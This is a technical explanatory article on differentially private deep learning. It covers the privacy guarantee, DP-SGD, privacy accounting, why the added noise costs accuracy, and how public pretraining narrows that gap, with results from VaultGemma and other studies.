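# Differentially private deep learning: the accuracy it costs and how far public data restores it

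## What differential privacy promises and how a network is trained under it

Differentially private deep learning means training neural networks under a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can influence the finished model. Ordinary training sets no such limit, and large networks sometimes memorize individual examples well enough to reproduce them.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a language model can reproduce its training data. They generated many texts with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, selected 1,800 to which the model gave a suspiciously high probability, and checked them against the training set. More than 600 were word-for-word copies. Some of the copied strings appeared in only one training document, and one copy contained a person's name, postal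 address, email address, phone number and fax number. GPT-2 was not overfitted in the usual sense, since its average loss on the training data was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. A small gap in average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised particular examples.

A good language model can guess a lot of text it has never seen, so reproducing a passage does not prove that the model memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a control group. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and of comparable passages from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those it had not, so about a quarter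 of the apparent hits were false. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Long verbatim matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation, though they are rare in a random sample of Wikipedia. They are much more common for some books. By a similar comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, and 100,000 queries per passage would reliably extract 12.3% of the book word for word.

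An attacker can also learn private information without recovering the training text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. If the training set consists of patients with one disease, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised training procedure, M. Because M uses random numbers, running it on a dataset D yields a probability distribution over possible models. Now take a second dataset D′ that is the same as D except that one of the two contains a single record that the other lacks. Datasets related in this way are neighbours. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

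Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S can be anything that someone might worry about, for instance all models that complete a certain prompt with Anna's phone number. Since either dataset can play the part of D, the inequality holds in both directions. Whatever happens when Anna's record is in the data would have happened with a similar probability had she stayed out. (Some papers define neighbours as datasets of equal size that differ in one record. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so an ε under that convention is a somewhat stronger promise.)

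The two numbers together are the privacy budget. The first, ε, sets the factor by which one record can change a probability. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. If an outcome has a probability of one in a million without Anna's record, including her record could raise it to as much as 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%, at ε = 8.

The second number, δ, is an allowance for failure. An algorithm that does nothing except publish each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it will expose one person on average. This is why Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, want δ below one divided by the number of records. A training procedure satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via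 Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) warns that anyone who reports a single pair can pick the δ that makes ε look small.

ε is easier to interpret as a limit on what a membership attacker can infer. If the attacker initially thinks a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, then by Bayes' rule, the probability that it was in, given the model, is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), apart from the slack that δ allows. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) derives this limit, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends it to any starting belief, with the odds growing by a factor of at most e^ε. The table gives the limits for the four values of ε that Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) propose as standard in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*.

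| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest certainty from a 50% starting belief | Highest certainty from a 1% starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

The table gives the worst that any procedure with a given ε could do, and in that worst case ε = 8 guarantees almost no privacy. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks this accurate do not exist for most practical procedures. For example, if a single number is published with just enough Gaussian noise for ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, is right about 80% of the time.

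Reconstructing a record is even harder than guessing membership. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, studied an attacker who knows the entire training set except for one record. They measure the privacy budget in ρ rather than ε; a ρ of about 1.05 implies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a record made of d numbers that vary roughly independently, they proved that no attack can reconstruct it accurately when ρ is far below d. They also built an attack on private linear regression that succeeds when ρ is far above d. If the data vary in only s directions, s replaces d. So a budget that gives weak protection against membership guessing may still protect a record's contents. Whether that is enough depends on whether membership itself is secret, as it would be for the patients above.

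Despite these complications, the guarantee is attractive because it holds whatever else the attacker knows and covers attacks not yet invented. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the training method and controls every training record except the one being protected. The guarantee does not stop a model from learning general facts. If a model trained on hospital records learns that a drug causes a rash, it can predict the rash in a patient who was never in the data without violating differential privacy. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) stress in *Advancing Differential Privacy* that differential privacy measures only part of what people mean by privacy.

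### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record" and leaves the user to decide what counts as a record. The chosen record, called the privacy unit, can be a training example such as a labelled image, a text sequence of fixed length, or everything one person has contributed. The same ε means quite different things depending on the unit.

Much of the literature assumes that each person contributes one example, in which case the distinction disappears. Cummings and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails for records of how people use a service. It also fails for the Enron corpus, which contains emails by employees of the bankrupt energy company. In the version used in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024), senders have a median of 2 training records and an average of 13.2, and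 one sender has 5,049.

The protection these people get from an example-level guarantee follows from a rule called group privacy. If a person's k records are removed one at a time, each removal can change a probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so the total change can reach e^(kε). The person's privacy budget is therefore kε, and δ grows to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1, the factor is 7.4 for the sender with two records and about 440,000 for a sender with thirteen, and the guarantee is meaningless for the sender with 5,049. Tighter formulas exist for the training algorithm described below, but they also give less protection to people who contribute more records.

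One usual remedy is to cap the number of records per person at some k and add enough noise that the bound on privacy loss is still acceptable after it is multiplied by k. The other is to treat each person as the unit during training, by drawing a batch of users, averaging the gradients of each user's records and limiting the size of that average. Both methods give everyone the same protection, however much they wrote.

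Developers often can't tell who wrote which text on the web, so they apply the privacy guarantee to sequences of tokens instead. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, from scratch with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences. Their sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the simple group privacy formula gives an ε of 14, which corresponds to a factor of e¹⁴, or more than a million.

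Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the announcement *VaultGemma*, say that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence but may well learn one that occurs in many. Tests are consistent with this. The developers prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, against 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without DP. They had no control group of unseen passages and could not confirm that VaultGemma had trained on the ones they chose, so some of the exact completions may be good guesses. Presumably not all of them are, since in one case the model supplied the second half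 of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters with no pattern to guess from. As Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not violate the per-sequence guarantee, which promises little for text that repeats.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction.

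The simplest way to make this private would be to train as usual and add noise to the final weights. Abadi and colleagues rejected that option because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift the final weights of a deep network, and noise large enough for the worst case would destroy the model. They limited the influence of each example at every step instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, builds on earlier work and remains the most popular method. In outline:

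```
Input: N examples, loss function, learning rate η, steps T,
       expected batch size B, clipping norm C, noise multiplier σ

weights ← starting weights
repeat T times:
    batch ← include each of the N examples with probability B/N
    for each example x in the batch:
        g(x) ← gradient of the loss on x alone
        g(x) ← g(x) / max(1, length of g(x) / C)         # clip
    total ← sum of all g(x)
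    total ← total + Gaussian noise, standard deviation σ·C,
                    drawn separately for every weight
    weights ← weights − η · total / B
output weights
```

The clipping line limits each example's influence. With a clipping norm of C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 0.3 is unchanged. After clipping, adding or removing one example can change the sum by at most C, however unusual the example is. Engineers also clip gradients to keep ordinary training stable, but there they can clip the average over the batch. That would not work here, because one example could still dominate the average. The program must therefore compute a separate gradient for every example, and Cummings and colleagues note that a naive implementation loses much of the speed of modern chips.

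Clipping alone gives no privacy, since someone comparing the exact sums with and without Anna could still see the difference. Hiding that difference takes noise, whose standard deviation is σ times C, proportional to the most that one example can contribute. Each weight in the network gets a separate random draw of this noise, which matters a great deal for large networks, as the next section explains.

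Dividing by B then shrinks the noise along with the sum, so the noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σ/B in units of the clipping norm. This quantity is called the noise-batch ratio. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that the noise multiplier σ typically governs the privacy, while the noise-batch ratio is a better guide to how well the model learns. VaultGemma was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989, which gives a noise-batch ratio of about one in a million.

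Choosing each batch at random also adds privacy. An example that is not in the batch has no influence on that step, and the attacker does not know which steps used it. If each example enters with probability q = B/N, the ε of a single step shrinks roughly in proportion to q. The proof of this assumes that batches are drawn at random, as in the pseudocode. Common practice is instead to shuffle the data once and cut it into equal batches, which is more convenient. VaultGemma's developers took the extra steps of drawing batches at random and then padding or trimming them to a fixed size.

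### Adding up the steps

A training run consists of thousands of such steps, and each reveals a little about the data. These privacy losses accumulate under a rule called composition. In its basic form, two computations on the same data with budgets (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differential privacy. The rule also covers repeated runs, so a developer who trains ten times on the same sensitive data to find a good learning rate has used more than the budget of the final run.

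Adding up the ε of each step is far too pessimistic for DP-SGD, because it assumes the worst outcome at every step. How much a step reveals depends on the noise drawn. This privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed result with Anna's record and the probability without it. It is sometimes large, usually small and sometimes negative, and over many steps the extremes tend to cancel out. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the loss through its moments (roughly speaking, averages of its powers), which add up from step to step. Under this method ε grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles ε.

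Their worked example has 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best earlier general theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, and the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26. The training and the resulting model are the same in both cases, and only the proof is better. Later accountants give even tighter bounds. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which accountant they used, because otherwise a better analysis can be mistaken for a better training method.

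In practice, people fix ε, δ, the dataset size, the batch size and the number of steps, then use software to find the smallest noise multiplier that meets the privacy target set by ε and δ.

Differential privacy has a property called post-processing, which means that nothing computed from the model can weaken the guarantee unless the computation uses the sensitive data again. After training, the developer can therefore publish the weights, answer unlimited queries or compress the model without further privacy accounting. Post-processing also allows a change inside the training loop. McKenna and colleagues replace the simple update in the last line with Adam, a more elaborate rule that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam uses only the noisy gradients, so the guarantee does not change.

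### Public data and the scope of the guarantee

The starting weights in the pseudocode can be random, as in the original algorithm, or come from a model already trained on other data without clipping or noise. Training that earlier model is called public pretraining, and the DP-SGD run that follows on the sensitive data is called private fine-tuning. Mokhtari and colleagues define public data as data free of any privacy constraints. In this field, "public" describes how the developer treats the data and does not guarantee that the data are harmless.

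When a model is pretrained on public data, the two neighbouring datasets in the definition are two versions of the fine-tuning data, and the public data are the same in both. The final (ε, δ) therefore covers one unit of the fine-tuning data and none of the public data. If Anna's medical note is in the fine-tuning set and her blog is in the pretraining set, the guarantee limits what the model reveals because of the note but not what it reveals because of the blog. Private fine-tuning also does not erase what the model memorised in pretraining, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. A later section covers how much personal information web-trained models have memorised and whether "public" is a fair word for their training data.

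VaultGemma avoids the problem by applying DP-SGD to all of pretraining. The guarantee still doesn't cover its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which Google had already built for its other models without DP.

Zero-shot use is at the other extreme. A developer applies a pretrained model to a task without training on the sensitive data, so ε is 0 for those data, regardless of what the model may have memorised from its pretraining. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend reporting zero-shot results next to private ones, because private fine-tuning that does no better has weakened the privacy guarantee without improving the results.

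The privacy gap is the performance a model loses when it is trained with DP instead of without it. Many studies measure performance as accuracy, the share of correct answers. Studies of medical classifiers more often use AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and random guessing scores 50%. Studies of language models use perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each point, and lower is better.

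Chua and colleagues found such a gap when they privately fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the Enron emails, with the sender as the privacy unit and at most ten records from each. Perplexity was 35.2 at ε = 1, 31.5 at ε = 3 and 28.5 at ε = 8, against 19.5 without privacy. On book summaries, with the book as the unit, the gap was much smaller at the same nominal budget: 27.0 at ε = 8 against 25.6 without privacy. The guarantee in the email experiment covers the Enron senders but not the people who appear on the web pages GPT-2 had learned from, including the person whose phone number Carlini and colleagues had extracted.

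## Theory: why the noise costs accuracy

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise to them, and these two changes to ordinary training cause privacy gaps like the one on the Enron emails. Clipping shortens some gradients and leaves others alone, which can turn their average in the wrong direction. This bias recurs at every step, so taking more steps does not average it out. The noise causes variance instead, because it averages to zero over many steps but can be very large at each one.

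In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measure the combined error from clipping and noise as the expected squared distance between the gradient that DP-SGD uses and the true gradient. This error is the sum of the squared clipping bias and the variance of the noise. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate η, they prove that a step lowers the expected loss by at least η/2 times the difference between the squared length of the true gradient and this error. A step therefore helps on average if the error is smaller than the squared length of the gradient. When the error is larger, the bound does not guarantee progress, although a low learning rate can still allow it if the error is mostly noise.

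### Clipping bias

Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give a small example of the bias. A model has a single weight x and three training examples at −3, −3 and 9, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from x. The best x is the mean, 1, where the three gradients (4, 4 and −8) cancel. Clipping them to a norm of 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so gradient descent moves x away from the optimum and towards the pair at −3. It stops at −2.5, where the clipped gradients (0.5, 0.5 and −1) cancel. This happens without any noise, and a smaller learning rate does not prevent it.

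Clipping biases the average gradient because gradients differ between examples. If they were all the same, clipping would shorten the average without changing its direction, and training would only be slower. Let s be the typical distance between one example's gradient and the average gradient, and let C be the clipping norm. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) proves that clipped SGD can stall where the true gradient still has a length of order min(s, s²/C), and that this is the worst case up to a constant factor. The result also applies to DP-SGD. A larger clipping norm reduces the bias, but in the worst case no fixed norm removes it. Adjusting the norm during training so that it always clips the same share of gradients does not remove it either, according to *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024).

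Clipping seems to do less harm to real gradients than in these worst cases. Chen and colleagues proved that if the gradients scatter symmetrically around their average, the clipped average still points in a direction that lowers the loss, even when clipping shortens almost all of them. They then projected gradients from DP-SGD runs on two real datasets onto random planes. The scatter was lopsided at the start but soon became roughly symmetric.

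Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, switching clipping and noise on separately. They did this for image and language models, both in training from scratch and in fine-tuning. Clipping without noise gave almost the same training curves as ordinary SGD, and training slowed when they added noise. They do name clipping as the main cause of the gap between private and ordinary training in fine-tuning, but that gap is small.

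Attempts to repair clipping also suggest that it is the smaller of the two problems. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, changed the clipping rule to cut less in directions where gradients tend to be large, while keeping the total noise the same. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points over plain DP-SGD on ImageNette, a small image dataset, and by half a point or less on eight other datasets. Their method removes only part of the bias, so larger gains remain possible.

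Raising C to reduce the bias also increases the noise. When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned a small image model on photographs of scenes, the best C was larger under strict privacy, even though the higher noise multiplier that strict privacy requires would by itself favor a smaller C. They attribute this to noisy training leaving more examples unlearned. Those examples keep producing long gradients, they suggest, and a small C removes most of their influence on the model. The accuracy loss is mainly in the hardest classes, which a later section discusses.

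### The length of the noise vector

With noise multiplier σ and batch size B, the noise on each weight in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B, and so an expected square of σ²C²/B². For d weights the expected squared length of the whole noise vector is d times that, so

length of noise ≈ √d · σC / B.

The approximation is very accurate for large networks. With a million weights, the length of the noise vector typically varies by less than 0.1% from one draw to the next. In units of the clipping norm, this length is √d times the noise-batch ratio.

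The useful part of the update does not grow with d in this way. Each clipped gradient has a length of at most 1 in these units, however many weights the network has, so the average gradient of a batch also has a length of at most 1. It reaches 1 only if all the gradients point in the same direction. Usually they partly cancel, and their average is much shorter.

*VaultGemma* has a billion weights and uses a noise multiplier of 0.614. Multiplying 0.614 by the square root of a billion, about 31,600, gives 19,400. Dividing that by a batch of 518,000 examples gives a noise length of about 0.04, far below the averaged gradient's maximum length of 1. With a batch of 1,024, the noise length is about 19, so the noise is at least about 19 times as long as the averaged gradient. The table extends the calculation to smaller networks and an intermediate batch.

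| Trained weights | Noise at B = 1,024 | Noise at B = 16,384 | Noise at B = 517,989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| 100 million | 6.0 | 0.37 | 0.012 |
| 1 billion | 19 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

The table holds the multiplier fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, so the columns do not share the same ε. With the same dataset and number of steps, a smaller batch uses each example less often, which permits a lower multiplier, but not nearly low enough to bring the noise back to 0.04. With a batch of 1,024, that would require a multiplier of about 0.0012, which adds too little noise to hide an example in any step that used it.

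At high multipliers the accounting is more forgiving. For a long run with T steps on n examples (N in the earlier pseudocode), the standard analysis that Xu and colleagues restate requires noise in the averaged gradient with a standard deviation, per weight, of order

C · √(T · log(1/δ)) / (εn).

In this regime, the ratio of the noise multiplier to the batch size doesn't depend on the batch size, because a larger batch needs a proportionally larger multiplier. So for a fixed number of steps, enlarging the batch reduces the noise a lot at first and then hardly at all.

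### From noise to slower learning

The noise is 19 times as long as the gradient, but it is spread over a billion directions, so its standard deviation along the gradient is only σ/B, or 0.0006 with the batch of 1,024. If the loss surface had a constant slope, the noise would cancel out over many steps and do no lasting harm. It does harm because the surface curves, so a random sideways move tends to raise the loss.

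Bu and colleagues express this in a formula for the expected drop in loss from one step. With the clipping norm set to 1, it is approximately

ηc·‖G‖² − (η²/2) · [ c²·GᵀHG + c²·tr(HΣ)/B + σ²·tr(H)/B² ].

G is the true gradient, and c is the average factor by which clipping rescales an example's gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvature over all d directions. Σ describes how much gradients differ between examples. The term before the bracket is the progress from moving downhill. The terms inside the bracket are the losses from overshooting, the random choice of examples and the privacy noise, in that order. If the average curvature per direction is h, then tr(H) = dh, and the privacy term is h times the squared length of the noise vector.

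A lower learning rate helps because halving η halves the progress per step but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter. However, the run then needs more steps to make the same progress, and more steps under the same privacy budget require more noise in each. Without DP, a developer can usually improve accuracy by training longer, but with DP the extra steps use up the privacy budget.

The formula also explains why DP training favors large batches. The loss from sampling examples at random falls in proportion to 1/B, while the loss from privacy noise falls in proportion to 1/B² at a fixed noise multiplier. McKenna and colleagues point out that in ordinary training, T steps on moderate batches of B examples teach a model about as much as B × T steps on single examples. Under DP, training on single examples would work far worse, because every step adds a full noise vector regardless of batch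 size. McKenna and colleagues also note that privacy noise outweighs sampling noise in most practical settings.

Batches can still be too large. If the developer can process only a fixed number of examples, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Bu and colleagues put the best batch size at about (σ/c) · √(tr(H)/GᵀHG), beyond which each extra example contributes less. Rehn and colleagues found the same limit when they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small images, for a fixed number of passes through the data. Under strict privacy, the total noise over the run, σ√T, was nearly the same for a wide range of batch sizes, but a run needed at least about 20 steps to do well, so moderate batches could beat very large ones.

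More data helps more reliably. In the accounting formula for long runs, ε and the dataset size n appear only as a product, so doubling the dataset halves the noise without changing ε. Extra data also lets a developer draw larger batches without using each example more often.

Smaller models help because the length of the noise vector grows with √d. A network with a quarter of the weights receives a noise vector half as long, although it can also learn less. The scaling laws fitted by McKenna and colleagues (covered in a later section) favour much smaller models under DP than without it. Since d counts only the weights being trained, freezing part of a network also reduces the noise. Rehn and colleagues mostly trained about 0.5% to 1.5% of the weights in their image models and froze the rest. Training 1% of the weights cuts the length of the noise vector to a tenth.

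### The convex bounds

These calculations describe DP-SGD, and another private algorithm might in principle do better. For convex losses the answer is known. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get caught in, as in logistic regression. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that the best possible private algorithm has, in the worst case, an excess error of order

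L · R · √d / (εn),

apart from logarithmic factors. The excess error is the average training loss of the private model minus the lowest average loss that any weights could achieve. As before, d is the number of weights, n the number of examples and ε the privacy parameter. L is the greatest length that one example's gradient can have, so it plays the part of the clipping norm. R is the diameter of the region in which the algorithm looks for weights. Bassily and colleagues set both L and R to 1 and add up the losses instead of averaging them, so in their paper the bound appears as √d/ε.

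The upper bound comes from a version of DP-SGD. After T steps, stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss has an excess error of about R/√T times the typical length of the gradients it uses. Here that length is at most L plus the length of the noise, which is about L√(dT)/(εn) by the accounting formula, ignoring the logarithm. Multiplying by R/√T gives LR/√T + LR√d/(εn). Taking more steps shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged, because the extra noise they require exactly offsets the benefit of averaging over them.

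For the lower bound, Bassily and colleagues constructed data on which every private algorithm does badly. Each record consists of d yes-or-no answers, coded as plus or minus 1/√d, and the loss is lowest when the weights point in the direction of the average record. An algorithm that found this direction accurately would reveal the average of each of the d answers. Earlier work had shown that no DP algorithm can estimate all these averages accurately with fewer than about √d/ε records. The loss is linear, so the difficulty does not come from complicated optimisation.

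Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with L = R = 1, a million examples at ε = 1 give an error of about 0.001 for a million weights and 0.03 for a billion. Keeping the error the same with a hundred times as many weights requires ten times as much data. If the loss curves upwards strongly in every direction, the bound improves to order d/(ε²n²), the square of the general bound.

How much this error matters depends on how large the error would be without privacy. A non-private model trained on n examples already has an error of order 1/√n on new data. Privacy adds a term of order √d/(εn), where d is the number of weights (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*). The privacy term is the smaller one when d is below ε²n. At ε = 1, privacy therefore adds little error for a model with fewer weights than examples, but modern neural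 networks often have far more weights than examples.

### When the number of weights matters less

Developers have fine-tuned models with hundreds of millions of weights with DP and lost little accuracy, even though the bound, taken at face value, suggests that networks this large would not work. To explain this, Li and colleagues argue that a large network's gradients may lie almost entirely in a few directions. The noise in all the other directions may do little harm, because moving the weights there barely changes the loss.

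To make this precise, choose the k directions that best capture the gradients of the average loss, and let G_k be the greatest length that any of these gradients has outside them. Suppose that G_k shrinks at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above 1/2. Li and colleagues proved that DP-SGD on a convex loss then has an excess error of order

G₀ · D · ( √(log(1/δ)) / (εn) )^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights does not appear. With c = 1 the exponent is 2/3, so a million examples at ε = 1 give an error of about 0.0001 for a network of any size, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the gradients lie entirely within r directions, r simply replaces d in the older bound.

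Li and colleagues let the weights take any value, while Bassily and colleagues confine them to a bounded region, so the two results do not contradict each other. In the hard example above, the average gradient always points in one direction, yet the error still grows with the dimension. This happens because the weight vector must stay inside a ball, and noise in the other directions takes up some of its limited length. Without that limit, the weights can move far enough in the useful direction, and the noise in the other directions does no harm. Neural networks usually have no such limit, so the newer setting is closer to practice.

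Li and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 10,000 records at ε = 2, in which they could set how much each coordinate affects the loss. The loss of the private solution grew with the dimension when all coordinates mattered equally, but stayed almost constant when their influence declined from one coordinate to the next. This decline was a little slower than the theorem requires, so its condition may be stricter than necessary.

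They then privately fine-tuned about 7 million weights of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At ε = 8 it reached about 90% accuracy, against 92% without privacy. They recorded the averaged gradients before adding noise, computed the directions in which these varied most, and trained again using only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 10, 20 or 100 directions. They still added noise to all 7 million coordinates. With 100 directions, the model did as well as it had with full gradients.

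Nearly everything the model learned on this task fitted into 100 directions. This result comes from one model and one easy task, and Li and colleagues say it does not fully confirm the condition in their theorem. The strength of the directions fell roughly as k^(−0.6), where k is a direction's rank. At that rate, the part of the gradient outside the top k directions would shrink more slowly than the theorem requires. The experiment also used the sensitive data without protection to find the directions, which is fine for a diagnosis but not for a private algorithm. The next section explains how some methods estimate the directions from public data instead.

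Bu and colleagues' formula leads to a similar conclusion without assuming convexity. The harm from noise depends on the total curvature, tr(H), which can be small even for a network with a billion weights if the loss surface is nearly flat in most directions. The number of weights therefore predicts the harm poorly when the curvature is very uneven.

### What remains open for neural networks

The guarantees are much weaker for neural networks because their loss is not convex. Xu and colleagues give a bound that holds for any smooth loss, under some assumptions about the gradients. It limits the smallest squared gradient length that training reaches, and it has three terms. The first shrinks as the number of steps grows, the second contains the squared length of the noise vector, and the third is a clipping bias that remains however long training lasts. A short gradient means only that the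 weights have reached a nearly level part of the loss surface, where the model could be excellent or useless. The bound also still grows with d, as does the one in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025), which holds with high probability instead of on average.

Bu and colleagues' formula describes actual networks more closely, but it approximates only a single training step. It assumes that clipping hardly changes the direction of the average gradient. Their conclusions about batch size also assume the best possible learning rate, which a developer could not compute without looking at the sensitive data. The formula can explain why training slows down, but it cannot predict the final accuracy.

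Bassily and colleagues' lower bound for convex losses rules out a private algorithm that does well on every loss function, since convex losses are a special case. But it doesn't show whether photographs or English text are anywhere near as hard as the worst case. For a network that starts from random weights, nobody has proved how much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable under privacy and how much a better algorithm than DP-SGD could recover.

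## Theory: what public data can and cannot restore

The lower bound of Bassily and colleagues applies to algorithms that see only the sensitive data. A developer who also has public data can use it to find starting weights in a good region of the loss surface, to identify the few directions in which gradients matter, or to learn how to scale the sensitive data so that the noise does less harm.

### Finding the directions that matter

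In a network with a million weights, the noise vector is √1,000,000 = 1,000 times as long as the typical noise on one weight. Suppose the developer knows 100 directions that contain nearly all of the useful gradient. The program can then keep only the part of the noisy gradient in those directions. The remaining noise is √100 = 10 times as long as the typical noise on one weight. With a noise multiplier of 1 and a batch of 1,000, the length of the noise vector falls from 1 to 0.01 clipping norms. However, training also loses any part of the true gradient outside the 100 directions.

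Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, find the directions with public examples. At each step their program computes the gradients of a small public dataset at the current weights, finds the k directions in which these gradients are strongest, and projects the noisy private gradient onto them. The projection is post-processing, so the (ε, δ) guarantee stays the same. For a convex loss with d weights, n private examples and m public ones, they prove an error of order

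k/(εn) + γ · ln d / √m,

where γ measures how complex the set of weights is that training might visit. The number of weights now enters only through its logarithm. The first term contains k and not √k, so for a million weights and 100 directions the proven gain over the general bound of √d/(εn) is tenfold, less than the noise length suggests. The proof also needs public data from the same distribution as the private data, k directions that stand out clearly from the others, and a small γ, which they support with observations of real training runs.

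In experiments, 100 examples set aside as public were too few to train an accurate classifier but enough to find useful directions for projecting the gradients. This projection clearly improved on DP-SGD under strict privacy.

Public data may not be essential for this purpose. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) gives differentially private algorithms that recover a low-dimensional subspace from the sensitive data alone, provided the data lie in or very close to it. Li and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, plain DP-SGD can adapt to gradients concentrated in a few directions without computing those directions. They offer this as a reason why privately fine-tuning all the weights of a pretrained language model need not do much worse than fine-tuning a small share of them.

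### Scaling the data

Suppose one feature of a record typically varies by 1,000 and another by 1. To leave most records intact, a developer has to clip them at a length above 1,000. The noise grows with the clipping length and is equally strong in every direction, so it obscures the variation in the second feature.

Cao, Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments*, avoid this by rescaling the private records before clipping them. They use the second-moment matrix of the public data, which holds the average product of every pair of features, to make the private records vary about equally in all directions. With high probability, every rescaled record then has length at most about √(d(1 + log n)), for n records with d features. The developer can therefore set the clipping threshold to that length without looking at the private data.

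The rescaling helps most in methods that invert a noisy second-moment matrix, such as linear regression. Inversion magnifies the noise in directions where the data vary little, and the rescaling leaves no such directions. The developer needs only a published matrix, not the raw public records. The proofs cover ridge and logistic regression, and again assume that the public and private data come from the same distribution. A later section covers methods that use public gradients in a similar way to train neural networks.

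### Choosing a basin

For neural networks, the weights from which private training starts seem to matter most. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Private training from random weights reached 64.9% accuracy at ε = 2. Pretraining on 4% of the training images, treated as public, added 7.1 percentage points. Other techniques, including averaging the weights from past steps and using public data to adapt the clipping, added only 2.8 more.

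Pretraining helps both private and ordinary training, but the gains differ so much in size that Ganesh and colleagues suspect it has a benefit specific to private training. They point to published scores on E2E, a task in which a model turns table entries into sentences. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely the sentences match human-written ones, and higher is better.

| | Without privacy | ε = 8 | Privacy gap |
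|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on public text | 69.46 | 63.19 | 6.27 |
| Random starting weights | 65.73 | 24.25 | 41.48 |
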